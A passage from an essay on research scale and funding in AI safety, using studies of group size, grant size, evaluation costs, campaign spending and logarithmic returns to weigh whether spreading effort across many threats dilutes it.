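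The fit also explains the lower critical mass, the size above which a small group gains more from a newcomer than a large group does. A newcomer adds 51 points to any large group, but would add about 32 to a group of 4, 51 to a group of 9 and 66 to a group of 13. The same pattern holds when existing staff move. If two people leave a group of 30 for a group of 12, the combined strength of the two groups rises by about 27 points. If they join a group of 4 instead, it falls by 34, although a large enough transfer would make up the loss.

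In this model, efficient scale is the upper critical mass, the size at which quality per head stops rising. Unlike on the S-shaped curve, each extra statistician above that size keeps adding the same amount, so growing further is unnecessary but does no harm.

In *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources*, Kenna and Berche (2010) used the plateau to argue against directing ever more money to the biggest universities. An earlier report had found that researchers in the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, were cited about as often as those in the 1994 Group, whose universities were smaller. Kenna and Berche attributed this to both associations already having many research groups past the bend. They wanted funders to build up medium-sized research groups instead.

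Kenna and Berche's plateau is flatter in some fields than in others. In applied mathematics, quality above the bend still rises by 0.31 points for each extra person, so merging two groups of 20 would increase their combined strength by about 16%. The slope also affects the hiring rule. A newcomer to a group of 40 applied mathematicians adds about 57 points, and a smaller group needs about 10 members before a newcomer adds as much there, not the 6 that Kenna and Berche give as the lower critical mass. Their formula *N*_k = *N*_c/2 compares the two rates at the same value of *N*, which works only when the line above the bend is nearly flat.

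### Other disciplines, including computer science

*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) repeated the exercise for more than twenty other subjects. The table gives a selection of those results, with the result for statistics added.

| Subject | Groups | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or less | 4 or less |
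| Economics | 35 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 10.7 ± 2.7 |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 12.5 ± 1.8 |
| Statistics | 29 | 9 ± 3 | 17.4 ± 5.6 |
| Politics and international studies | 59 | 12.5 ± 2.1 | 25.0 ± 4.1 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25.3 ± 4.7 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 40.8 ± 8.0 |
| Computer science, smallest estimate | 81 | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 11.3 ± 4.7 |
| Computer science, middle estimate | 81 | 16.3 ± 4.3 | 32.5 ± 8.5 |
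| Computer science, largest estimate | 81 | 24.6 ± 5.0 | 49.1 ± 10.0 |

The order is mostly as expected, with subjects people tend to work on alone at the top and subjects that need laboratories or hospitals further down. Kenna and Berche found no bend in the data for pure mathematics. The smallest group had four members, so they inferred that every group was already above the size where the bend would occur.

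Computer science is the subject closest to technical AI safety, and its result is the least settled. Three positions for the bend fitted the same 81 groups almost equally well, explaining 41%, 43% and 45% of the variation in quality. Kenna and Berche suggested that computer science is several subjects with different working habits. This is plausible, since a theorist and a team that builds large software systems have little in common, but Kenna and Berche did not separate the groups by type to check. The same paper could therefore be cited for a critical mass in AI safety of anywhere from about 6 to about 25.

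They also left out the engineering disciplines because they saw no clear pattern there. Berche and colleagues nevertheless wrote that all the quantitative evidence supported the model.

### Does size cause quality?

Among the statistics groups, quality followed size only loosely. Nottingham's 9 people scored 46, about 14 points more than the model predicts, while Salford had nearly 10 people and scored 23. Only five of the 29 groups were above the bend. If there were no bend, chance would produce a change of slope this large about one time in five, so Kenna and Berche could not rule out a single straight line. They also tried smooth curves, and a quadratic explained 59.9% of the variation and a logarithmic curve 57.9%, compared with 60.3% for their own model. The scores are good evidence that larger groups did better per head, but only weak evidence that the advantage stops at a particular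 size.

Quality might also produce size, because a successful department wins grants, attracts applicants and grows. Kenna and Berche accepted that this happens but denied that it is the main cause of the correlation. They argued that if it were, size and quality would rise together up to the maximum score, without a bend. Their reply depends on the evidence for the bend, which is good in applied mathematics but weak in statistics and chemistry. Even a clear bend might have another cause, since a successful department can run out of posts or office space while its work continues to improve.

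Another problem is that the panels graded publications and other academic work by originality, significance and rigour. A panel could rate an AI safety group highly for elegant papers that make no AI system safer, or give a low score to a group that finds a dangerous flaw and reports it privately to the developer.

The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933 provides a better test of cause and effect. Some departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics lost many members, including some of the best scientists in the world, while others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how productive the remaining staff were. If links between colleagues produce most of a group's strength, those who stayed in the depleted departments should have published less or worse work afterwards. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), the economist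 Fabian Waldinger found no such effect, even when the lost colleagues were outstanding.

This counts against a model in which 16 statisticians get most of their output from working with one another. It does not refute the model for modern research, because scientists in the 1930s wrote far more papers alone than scientists do now. But Waldinger's method, unlike a single year of assessment scores, can separate cause from correlation, so his result is a reason to doubt that merging two groups of 8 would raise their output by half.

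Kenna and Berche found no group size at which quality suddenly improves, and they do not claim that small groups fail. Berche and colleagues described the change at the critical mass as barely noticeable. In the statistics fit, a researcher working alone scores about 17, a third of the quality per head of a large group, and a group of 4 scores about 23. These are real losses, but they are smaller than the loss for a village fire pump, which delivers no water at all with three volunteers. The best-known attempt to measure critical mass in research therefore does not support the third premise in its strict form, that efforts below the minimum achieve next to nothing.

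### Laboratories and their leaders

The pattern seems to reverse for single laboratories. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, emailed 2,849 British biologists who led research groups and got usable answers from 398. The average group had 7.3 members, including the leader, and had published 22 papers in five years. The number of papers rose with the 0.57th power of group size, so a group twice as large published only about 48% more. Citations per paper and journal prestige barely rose with size.

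Cook and colleagues fitted the total number of papers against group size and found that a straight line did as well as any curve. A leader alone accounted for about 10 papers in five years, and each additional member for about 1.9, whether the group was small or large. Papers per head fell in larger groups because the leader's large contribution was spread over more people, so the fall does not show that large laboratories waste people's time.

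By this estimate, twelve people produce about 39 papers as two laboratories of six and 31 as one laboratory of twelve. The extra papers come from making one ordinary member a second leader, which a field can do only if it has somebody suitable. Cook and colleagues pointed out that hiring more leaders would probably lower their average quality. They also calculated that small groups lose their advantage per pound if a leader costs five times as much as another member, but thought so large a ratio unlikely in Britain. For AI safety teams, the shortage of experienced supervisors may matter more than the pay ratio.

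The biologists' and the statisticians' results are compatible. Kenna and Berche's groups consist mostly of people who would count as leaders in Cook's survey, and a panel's judgement of quality measures something different from a count of papers. A university could follow both results by putting many small laboratories in one corridor.

### One large grant or several small ones

Scale can also be measured by funding, which researchers have studied more often than headcount. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian scientists in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who held grants from the same national council. They related grant size to each scientist's number of papers, total citations to those papers, citations to the best paper, and number of papers among the most cited in the field. The exponents for these relationships ranged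 from 0.22 to 1.14, and none was clearly above 1, as it would be if returns increased with funding. Grant size never explained more than 28% of the variation between scientists.

Fortin and Currie compared single scientists with pairs of scientists who each had half as much money. On average, the pair's best paper received more citations than the single scientist's, and the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers. The comparison addresses a frequent reply from supporters of large grants, that a few great discoveries matter more than the total number of papers. Results vary so much between scientists with equal funding that supporting a second scientist is worth more than giving the first one more money. Scientists' output also did not predictably rise when they got larger grants in the following period.

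There may have been a threshold at roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, below which the amount of money seemed to make no difference, but too few scientists had grants that small to be sure. When Fortin and Currie excluded scientists below this apparent threshold, the exponent for the number of papers in animal biology rose from 0.40 to 0.98, meaning that the number of papers grew almost in proportion to the size of the grant.

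Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied a much larger sample of 12,720 researchers in Québec, using their grants from 1998 to 2012 and papers from 2000 to 2013. The exponents relating funding to output were between 0.08 and 0.32, so doubling a researcher's funding would raise output by 25% at most. In most cases, output rose quickly up to about 50,000 Canadian dollars a year and more slowly after that. In natural sciences and engineering, output began to fall at about 300,000 dollars a year.

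These exponents can change a lot when a few outliers are removed. In natural sciences and engineering, Mongeon and colleagues removed 60 outliers from a sample of 3,142, and the exponent for the number of papers rose from 0.32 to 0.92. For highly cited papers it rose from 0.24 to 1.22, the only case of increasing returns in the study. The outliers included the 20 best-funded people in the field, who had 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published 5 times as many papers. Many of them were deans or heads of department, who may have lent their names to applications while others spent the money. Returns probably diminish for most researchers, but the exact rate is unreliable.

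Neither threshold applies directly to AI safety. The grants in Fortin and Currie's study paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, and Mongeon and colleagues excluded the main Canadian programme for research infrastructure. A Canadian professor can do useful work on $25,000 because a university provides a salary and a building. An independent safety group has to pay for both from its grants, so its minimum would be several times higher even if the research itself cost the same.

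Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) reviewed this literature in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, narrowing 3,567 search results to 92 papers. Of these, 24 had data on both funding size and research performance, and most of the 24 found that returns stagnated or diminished above some grant size, which differed between fields and countries. The reviewers listed the need for critical mass and the risk of diluting resources among the arguments for concentration, so the dilution argument has a long history in science policy. They also cited Kenna and Berche among the arguments for concentration, although those two had argued against ever greater concentration.

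In an article for Research Professional News, Aagaard and colleagues called the results of their review "not clear-cut" and wrote that many of the studies had conceptual problems. More than half of the papers they reviewed concern the United States or Canada, and nearly half deal with medicine. They excluded work on how money is divided among departments, institutions and disciplines, so their finding that dispersal usually does better applies to people and groups, not to whether a country should fund fewer subjects.

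### Clusters, and what small teams are good at

A small team may get some of the benefits of size from other researchers nearby. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), Enrico Moretti tracked the patents of about 110,000 American inventors. Inventors who moved to a city with more people in their field patented more, but the effect was modest. A cluster twice as large went with roughly 5% more patents per inventor each year. Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak shrank as digital cameras replaced film. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became about a fifth less productive than similar inventors elsewhere.

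Moretti and Waldinger reached different conclusions about whether nearby colleagues matter, perhaps because modern industrial inventors depend on local suppliers and specialised staff, as German mathematicians in 1933 did not. Even Moretti's effect is far smaller than Kenna and Berche's, in which going from 8 statisticians to 16 raises quality per head by half. But Moretti's effect extends across organisations, so five people in a city with hundreds of others in the same field are less isolated than their team's size suggests.

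Counting papers or patents also hides differences in what teams produce. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it had replaced that work. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop recent and popular ideas. The pattern held when the same person moved between small and large teams, so it doesn't arise only because unusual people prefer small teams.

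Wu, Wang and Evans define a team as the list of authors on one paper, so a department of 50 can contain many small teams. If their finding applies to AI safety, the best team size depends on what the field lacks. Running thousands of tests on a new model is work for a large team. A field that does not yet know how to align a system more capable than its overseers may need new ideas more than large teams.

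### From teams to threat types

An even split of the technical workforce would give each of Open Philanthropy's research areas about 29 people. That is more than every lower critical mass in Kenna and Berche's table and most of the upper ones, though not the one for medicine or the two larger estimates for computer science. If the people in each area worked together, few of the areas would look too small by this standard.

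AI safety researchers don't all work together. More than half of the technical organisations counted have five people or fewer, which is below even the smallest estimate for computer science. On the three computer science fits, a team of five reaches 44% to 69% of the quality per head of a group at the upper critical mass. If we take the fits at face value and ignore Waldinger, merging two such teams would raise quality per head by 14% to 35%. The comparison is rough, because the British groups were mostly established academics and many AI safety workers are junior. Still, if AI safety suffers from dilution, the cause is more likely to be its many tiny organisations than its long list of threats.

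The number of threat types the field can cover depends on how many teams each threat needs, as well as on team size. Suppose the largest estimate is right and a good group needs 49 people. The 600 technical workers would then fill twelve groups, enough for three on each of four threat types. If one good group is enough to make progress on a threat, the field could easily cover four types and could cover as many as twelve. If loss of control needs twenty groups trying different approaches, the whole field is too small to cover even that threat.

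The studies of teams and grants therefore give a lower bound for the minimum scale *m* in the fourth premise, but no upper bound. A single-team effort probably works less well with fewer than a few dozen people, though the threshold may be much lower if the smallest estimate is right. The evidence on grants is even less specific about subject matter. A funder who followed Fortin and Currie's advice would replace one large grant with several small ones, but could give them all to people working on biological misuse or each to a different threat.

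## Costs that must be paid before any result

A team of three may be large enough to run a project but still need a laboratory, a set of test questions or an advertising budget before it can achieve anything. These are *fixed costs*, which a project must pay in full before it produces any result, whatever the size of the result. A budget below the fixed cost *F* produces nothing. Each dollar beyond *F* may add less than the one before, but the returns as a whole are still roughly S-shaped. Fixed costs could therefore create the minimum scale that the studies of team size did not find.

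### A trial with 153 beginners

The best-documented case is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance, using harmless materials, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

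Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from making a beginner a quarter less likely to succeed to making success more than twice as likely. A government deciding whether to demand stronger safeguards could reasonably act differently at each end of the range.

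The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At those rates, 150 participants would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% *power*). Only nine people finished, and eight of them would have had to be in the AI group for the result to be statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that one or two lucky participants could swing the outcome.

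### How many participants a clear answer needs

If a fraction *p*₁ of one group succeeds and *p*₂ of the other, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

8.56 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

for 90% power, using the same one-sided 5% test as Hong and colleagues. Their expected rates give 72 per group, close to the 75 they calculated. The next table uses the completion rate they actually saw in the internet group. The first row is their estimate for the core sequence, and the second applies the estimate for a typical task to that sequence. The last column is for 95% power, the standard that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends because overlooking a dangerous effect costs more than a false alarm.

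| True effect of AI on completion | Participants, 90% power | Participants, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% to 8.7% (1.32 times) | 5,440 | 6,870 |
| 6.6% to 9.3% (1.42 times) | 3,280 | 4,140 |
| 6.6% to 13.2% (2 times) | 700 | 880 |
| 6.6% to 19.7% (3 times) | 220 | 280 |

The minimum number of participants depends heavily on what researchers measure. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at growing cells, and detecting a 1.42-fold improvement on a task that easy would take only about 130 people. If the estimate pooled across tasks stayed at 1.42, about 530 participants would narrow its interval enough to rule out the possibility of no effect. But some of the interval's width comes from differences between tasks, and researchers can reduce that part only by adding tasks.

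The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. An even split of Open Philanthropy's $40 million would give one research area about that much money. The trial cost roughly $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial able to detect a doubling would cost $8.6 million, and one able to detect a 1.42-fold effect would cost $41 million. Both estimates are probably too high, since a larger trial would not need to design its tasks twice.

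A trial gains power gradually as it adds participants, so 90% power is not a threshold like the one for the village fire pump. Suppose AI really doubles the completion rate. The first 153 participants raise the chance of a significant result from 5% (the false-alarm rate) to 39%. Another 153 raise it to 62%, a third batch to 77% and a fourth to 86%, so each batch adds less than the one before. Very small trials do have a floor. With 50 people, for example, no result could be significant unless at least five of them finished. Above that floor, the threshold is the work of designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and equipping a laboratory before the first participant arrives.

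An imprecise trial can also be worth having. Hong and colleagues reported that forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about the trial and how its results changed their views of biological risk. According to METR, several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also established how often beginners succeed without AI, which experts had disputed. A repeat of the same size would have about an 86% chance of detecting an uplift of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a result that would matter for policy.

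A study needs fewer participants to detect a larger effect. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a significant benefit from AI agents in reproducing the results of 20 papers, with only five participants. But five people were too few to show whether the benefit holds in every field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, says that evaluators often have to settle for small samples but should not overstate the results.

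### Test suites and the people who calibrate them

An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks for testing AI models. METR put the cost of two biology suites at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, so each question cost over $1,200. A suite with a tenth of the questions would be cheaper but much less precise.

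METR's suite consists mostly of software and research tasks. METR expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes. METR therefore needs to know how long people take on each task. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon came out at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

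METR gives no price for these measurements. If each of the 26 unmeasured tasks needs three successful eight-hour attempts by skilled people paid $100 an hour, the wages would be about $62,000, or $125,000 if half the attempts fail. So money alone probably does not explain why the tasks remain unmeasured. Someone also has to find qualified people willing to spend a day or more on each task, and then check their work.

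The price rises as models improve. At the same assumed wage, three attempts at a task that takes a month (160 hours) cost $48,000, and 26 such tasks cost $1.25 million. Measuring higher reliability is expensive too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks. A model would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, and METR's whole suite has fewer tasks than that.

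Measurements that take little work can mislead. The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* used METR's data to compute a different kind of horizon, based on where the success rates of people and models cross. When its author assumed that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moved less, from early to late 2026.

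### Compute and access to models

Most AI experiments involve no human participants, as *Reproducibility* (2025) points out, so researchers can collect large samples. Distinguishing a model that succeeds 6.6% of the time from one that succeeds 9.3% of the time takes 3,280 attempts, the same number as in the trial. If each attempt costs a dollar, the total is $3,280 instead of $41 million. Repeating one task thousands of times doesn't replace testing many tasks, but a single researcher with a modest grant can often reach high statistical power.

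Researchers can rent computing power by the hour, so it is one of the most divisible costs in the field. It becomes a large fixed cost only when an experiment requires something indivisible, such as training a large model from scratch. A group that studies a small model avoids this cost, but then has to argue that its findings apply to larger ones.

Some work requires access to particular models as well as money. The biology trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and an outside group presumably needs a developer's cooperation to get such models. Developers can also withdraw models, which is partly why METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 in its earlier dataset. Permission has no market price, but like a fixed cost, it must be secured before an experiment that depends on it can begin.

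### Campaigns against an opponent

In a political campaign, the amount that counts as enough depends on what the other side spends. Economists often represent this with a contest formula. If one side spends *x* and its opponent spends *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ),

where *r* measures how strongly the outcome depends on relative spending. This is the Hill function from the allocation problem, with the opponent's spending in place of the constant *k*.

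With *y* fixed, returns increase until *x* reaches *y*[(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1)]^(1/*r*). If *r* is 1 or less, the bracketed term is not positive, so returns diminish from the first dollar. When *r* is 2, the efficient scale is *y*, just as it was *k* before.

Suppose the opponent spends $8 million. If *r* is 1, the first million dollars buys an 11% chance of winning, and the fifteenth adds less than 2 percentage points. If *r* is 2, the first million buys only a 1.5% chance and the fifth adds about 8 points, so a small campaign is mostly a waste in this case but not in the first.

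Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules, raised over $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which favours stricter oversight, had a goal of $50 million in early 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), which also reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported before the election that Public First's main organisation had raised $80 million.

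Public First started with less money than Leading the Future but seems to have spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. The formula gives Bores a 65% chance of winning if *r* is 1 and 78% if *r* is 2. He lost, but one loss is compatible with either value.

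The overall results are just as little help in estimating *r*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Donors with far more money also lost. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Elon Musk spent $205 million in Texas on a failed Senate campaign. The formula also leaves out popularity and the state of the economy, which affect elections too.

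Passing a law may have a spending threshold even if winning a single vote does not. If *r* is 1, supporters who spend *x* against opponents who spend *y* have an *x*/(*x* + *y*) chance of winning a vote. If a bill must win two independent votes, their chance of winning both is 4% when they spend a quarter as much as their opponents, 11% when they spend half as much and 25% when they match them. Each extra dollar helps supporters more than the last until *x* is half of *y*. Opponents need to win only one of the votes, so each extra dollar helps them less than the last, starting from the first. Real votes are not independent, which weakens the effect, but the result fits NDTV Profit's observation that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one.

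### Work with almost no minimum

A theorist who wants to define a concept, find a flaw in an argument or prove a theorem needs time, a salary and access to the literature. At an assumed $150,000 a year, the trial's budget would pay for almost 13 years of such work. The work can also be divided into small projects, since half a year may be enough for one good paper. This is consistent with Kenna and Berche, who did not find a critical mass in pure mathematics. A field of only theorists could assign one to each of many threats without leaving any project too small to cover its fixed costs.

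Some small projects are cheap because they rely on work that others have already paid for. The 444-billion-minute post did not require its author to time any programmers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) similarly estimated horizons from existing benchmarks without rerunning the experiments, although it warned of large errors where the data were not detailed enough. A conceptual paper about biological misuse may depend on a trial that its author could never afford.

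### Who can pay, and how often

One reply to the dilution argument is that several efforts can share a fixed cost, or a government or company can pay it once, so the field doesn't have to pay it separately for every threat. How well this works depends on the activity.

Hong and colleagues had grants for the biology trial from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Sharing the trial between threats is harder than funding it, because a laboratory for growing cells is no use for studying cyberattacks. METR noted that the trial directly addressed only one way of misusing AI, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. Paying for one trial is also not enough, because four new frontier models appeared while this one was under way. METR proposed repeating such trials every six months, which would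 cost $3.8 million a year at the original price.

A field with 1,100 workers could still manage this. Running trials of the same size twice a year for each of four threat types would cost about $15 million a year and employ 32 people, if each trial needed four people for a year. METR said the main obstacle was a shortage of talent, especially people good at running operations. It also wrote that "most costs are fixed", since adding another AI model to a trial is simple once the participants are there. Sharing an experienced team would therefore help more than sharing a laboratory.

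The reply works best for evaluation software and data, because one group can use them without leaving less for others. METR built its own testing software in 2023 and later moved to Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute that can run tests for several kinds of threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Latest from the FMF* that it had supported the Virology Capabilities Test through its AI Safety Fund and that safety teams, regulators and academics could now use the test. But METR noted that models beat most benchmarks within months, so whoever paid for the first set of test questions soon has to pay for another.

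Compute is harder to share, because two experiments can't use the same processor hour. *Reproducibility* proposes that public computing centres give researchers free processor time to raise the statistical power of their experiments. This would remove the cost for small groups, but they would still compete for hours. A company can give many groups access to a model at little extra cost, if it is willing to let outsiders look for faults in it.

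A single campaign can easily serve several threats, since a legislator who favours oversight can vote on biological misuse one month and loss of control the next. Companies can also help fund it. Half of the $80 million that Scripps News reported came from Anthropic, though Sledge notes that the company barred a nonprofit associated with Public First from spending its donations on elections. But no single payment decides a contest. Leading the Future's part in defeating Bores mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Either side can increase the minimum the other must spend by raising more money, or reduce it by spending in a way that drives away its own donors.

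## How returns fall as a research field grows

A single project may need a large sum before it produces anything, but in many research fields that have grown for decades, each extra dollar seems to buy less than the one before. The main argument against concentrating on a few threats starts from this pattern. If the first work on a threat is the most valuable, the next dollar should go to the threat that has received the least, and a small field should cover many threats.

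The Oxford researcher Cotton-Barratt, whose project on priorities in AI safety assumed diminishing returns, made the idea precise in a series of essays. He proposed a *law of logarithmic returns*, under which each doubling of resources in an area with many unrelated problems adds about the same benefit. He used "law" loosely, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years.

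### Where the logarithm comes from

Cotton-Barratt began with the list of problems a field could work on. He assumed that the resources needed to solve them range over several orders of magnitude, that problems needing more resources are on average worth no more than those needing fewer, and that no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

A hypothetical field has 40 problems, each worth one unit of benefit. Ten take 1 person-year each to solve, ten take 10, ten take 100 and ten take 1,000. Researchers who prioritize the most benefit per person-year will start with the problems that require the least work.

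| Total person-years | Problems solved | Cost of each of the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 110 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,110 | 30 | 100 |
| 11,110 | 40 | 1,000 |

Each increase of roughly tenfold solves ten more problems, so each doubling solves about three.

For an exact version, suppose that costs lie evenly on a logarithmic scale above some minimum *c*₀, with *k*/*c* problems per unit of cost near any cost *c*. Solving every problem up to cost *c* brings *k* ln(*c*/*c*₀) units of benefit. It takes *k*(*c* − *c*₀) in resources, because *k*/*c* problems at a price of *c* each come to *k*. If *R* stands for the resources, substituting for *c* gives

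benefit = *k* ln(1 + *R*/(*kc*₀)).

This is the same kind of curve as in the earlier example of four unequal threats with no threshold. The marginal return is *k*/(*kc*₀ + *R*), which is highest for the first dollar. Once the field has used up its cheapest problems, the marginal return is close to *k*/*R*, so a field with twice the resources gets about half as much from the next dollar.

Real researchers don't know in advance how hard each problem will be, so Cotton-Barratt also considered researchers who know nothing about the difficulty of the problems and work on all of them at once. In one example, an area has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, which makes the hardest about 125 times as hard as the easiest. Going from 1,000 units of work to 2,000 then divides the marginal return by about 1.4, whereas the logarithmic law predicts 2. With 200 problems the figure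 is 1.9. He doubted that even the discrepancy with 100 problems matters much in practice, because it comes from researchers running out of problems, and solving problems usually raises new ones.

The law can apply to a single threat or to AI safety as a whole. Suppose two threats each have 40 problems like those above, and the field has 220 person-years to spend. If everyone works on one threat, they solve 21 problems. If they split equally between the two, they solve 40, because they finish the easy problems on both lists before starting on any hard ones.

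### Exponential growth and steady progress

A field with logarithmic returns makes total progress of *k* ln *R* from resources *R*. If its resources grow exponentially, *R* = *R*₀e^(*gt*), then its progress equals *k* ln *R*₀ + *kgt*, which rises by the same amount every year. The field therefore needs exponential growth in resources to keep progressing at a constant rate. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources of science grew exponentially, and concluded that returns must be logarithmic.

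Cotton-Barratt also cited drug development, where the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown about linearly with time although research spending has grown exponentially. Another of his examples was manufacturing, where each doubling of production tends to cut unit costs by a fixed percentage. He suggested that manufacturers find improvements as they produce and that the savings from these improvements compound. If the number of improvements grows logarithmically with production, each doubling then cuts costs by a fixed percentage. He interpreted Moore's law as a case of the same effect.

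Funders can also use the corollary to estimate what extra research is worth. In his illustration, medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, so each 3% increase in the total resources spent on it adds about 0.6 months.

These examples fit the law, but Cotton-Barratt chose them to illustrate it, and other causes could produce the same straight line. He acknowledged that drug approvals may have slowed for reasons besides the loss of easy discoveries. In AI safety, the fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year, which doubles their number about every 3.6 years. If returns are logarithmic, this hiring has kept annual progress roughly level. The field has no agreed measure of progress that could confirm or refute this.

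### The first years of a field

Cotton-Barratt expected his law to fail at the very beginning of a field, when returns may be higher than it predicts, and at the very end, when they may be lower. The first exception matters here because supporters of the dilution argument worry about efforts that have barely begun.

His evidence was a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The first-rate number rose with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with the square root of the total in new ones.

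If output equals the square root of the number of people, returns still diminish from the start. The first person adds 1 unit, the second 0.41, the third 0.32, the hundredth 0.05 and the four-hundredth 0.025. Each doubling of the number of people adds more output than the previous doubling, which can look like increasing returns, but it also requires adding twice as many people. With 100 people and two equally important new threats, putting everyone on one threat produces 10 units, while dividing them equally produces about 14.

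Wagner-Döbler's result is therefore no evidence for a minimum scale, but his method could easily have missed one, because a subject that died when too few people worked on it would leave hardly any contributors to count. Cotton-Barratt had a different concern: the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

### How steeply returns fall

Economists often use a more general formula in which the marginal return is proportional to *R*^(−*η*), where the constant *η* (eta) sets how steeply that return falls. They call such returns *isoelastic* because a given percentage increase in resources always reduces the marginal return by the same percentage. Total benefit grows with the logarithm of resources when *η* is 1, and with their square root when *η* is ½.

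In 2021, Open Philanthropy used the formula with *η* set at 0.375 to plan its support for GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities working mostly on health in poor countries. The table compares this value with others. The last column shows how much more the next dollar achieves on a threat with $1 million than on an equally important threat with $100 million.

| *η* | Type of return | Fall in marginal return when funding doubles | Advantage of the threat with $1 million |
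|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 0% | None |
| 0.375 | Open Philanthropy's value for GiveWell | 23% | 5.6 times |
| 0.5 | Square root | 29% | 10 times |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 50% | 100 times |

The value of *η* also determines how much more a funder can spend if it lowers its standards. If it accepts grants half as good as before, it can spend twice as much in total under logarithmic returns, and more than six times as much if *η* is 0.375.

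Open Philanthropy (2022) expected returns to research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic than returns to GiveWell's charities, because research and advocacy depend more on people. It illustrated the difference with invented figures that compare each grant with giving the same money to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. The first $10 million for malaria nets might do 1,100 times as much good and the next $10 million 1,000 times as much, since the charity can move on to a slightly less malarial district. For research into malaria treatments, the figure might drop from 2,000 to 500 because there aren't enough specialists to hire. This drop doesn't depend on easy problems running out, and it would be smaller if the funder had time to train more people.

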